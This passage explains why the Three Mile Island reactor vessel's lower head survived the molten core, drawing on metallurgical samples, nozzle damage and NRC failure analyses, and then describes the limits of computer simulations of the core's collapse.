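### Why the vessel held

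The molten material came to rest on the vessel's steel while the primary system was still under high pressure. An international project that began in 1988 cut 15 prism-shaped samples from the vessel's lower head to find out how close the steel had come to failing.

Steel of this kind changes its crystal structure above 727°C, and traces of the change remain after the steel cools. Metallurgists used the grain and hardness of each sample to estimate how hot it had been. They found an oval hot spot, about 0.8 by 1 meter, that had reached 1,100°C and may have stayed at that temperature for as long as 30 minutes. Five centimeters deeper, the steel had been at least 100°C (±50°C) cooler. The rest of the lower head seems to have stayed below 727°C, although the NRC reported that one laboratory found signs of higher temperatures in a sample well away from the hot spot.

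Instruments entered the vessel through metal tubes called nozzles, which rose from the lower head. In the hot spot, some nozzles had melted down to stubs. Another, more than 9 inches tall, was buried in debris but undamaged, so the depth of debris alone did not determine the damage. Surface deposits on the nozzles suggest that an early layer of molten material had frozen against the steel and shielded it before the rest flowed over the top. The examiners also found silver and cadmium on the nozzles and inside cracks in the vessel's stainless-steel lining, a sign that control-rod material had arrived before the fuel. The cracks stopped at the thicker carbon steel behind the lining.

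The NRC had analysts calculate the margin against four kinds of failure: a molten stream bursting an instrument tube outside the vessel, pressure forcing a tube out of its hole, the whole lower head giving way, and a local failure at the hot spot. The examinations suggested that the first was unlikely, because fuel that ran into the nozzles had frozen before it got through the lower head.

The steel in the hot spot also cooled surprisingly fast, at 10 to 100°C a minute. Heat takes roughly *L*²/*α* to spread through a layer of thickness *L*, where *α* measures how readily the material conducts heat compared with how much it stores. For 24 centimeters of solid uranium oxide, about the height of the buried nozzle, that is most of a day. Water must therefore have reached the steel by a shorter path, probably through cracks in the debris or a narrow gap underneath it. The debris had hardly stuck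 to the vessel when workers broke it out, which makes a gap plausible, but no one measured one.

### Where the computer models fall short

The early hours are easier to model because the core still has its original shape and the plant's pressure and temperature records provide a check. Once the core begins to collapse, the results depend much more on the modelers' inputs. Takanami and colleagues simulated the period from 100 to 174 minutes four times in the program MAAP5, using assumed water flows and changing only the rate of the zirconium reaction. A slower reaction tended to produce less hydrogen and leave the greatest concentration of material higher in the core, while a faster one did the reverse. A model therefore has to match both the amount of hydrogen and the position of the debris, since matching only one is weak evidence that it simulates the melting correctly.

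Their runs stop just before the pump restart, where the modeling becomes even harder. A program has to represent brittle rods breaking up, steam forcing its way through rubble, and a crust that holds for 50 minutes and then fails on one side. Modelers know from the instruments when the crust failed, but nobody measured its strength or the size of the hole. The bottom of the vessel is similarly hard to model. If a model treats the debris as an unbroken slab lying against the steel, the steel stays hot for hours, contrary to what the metallurgists found. To reproduce the cooling, modelers have to add paths for the water, and they can only choose the size of those paths by working backward from the vessel's survival.
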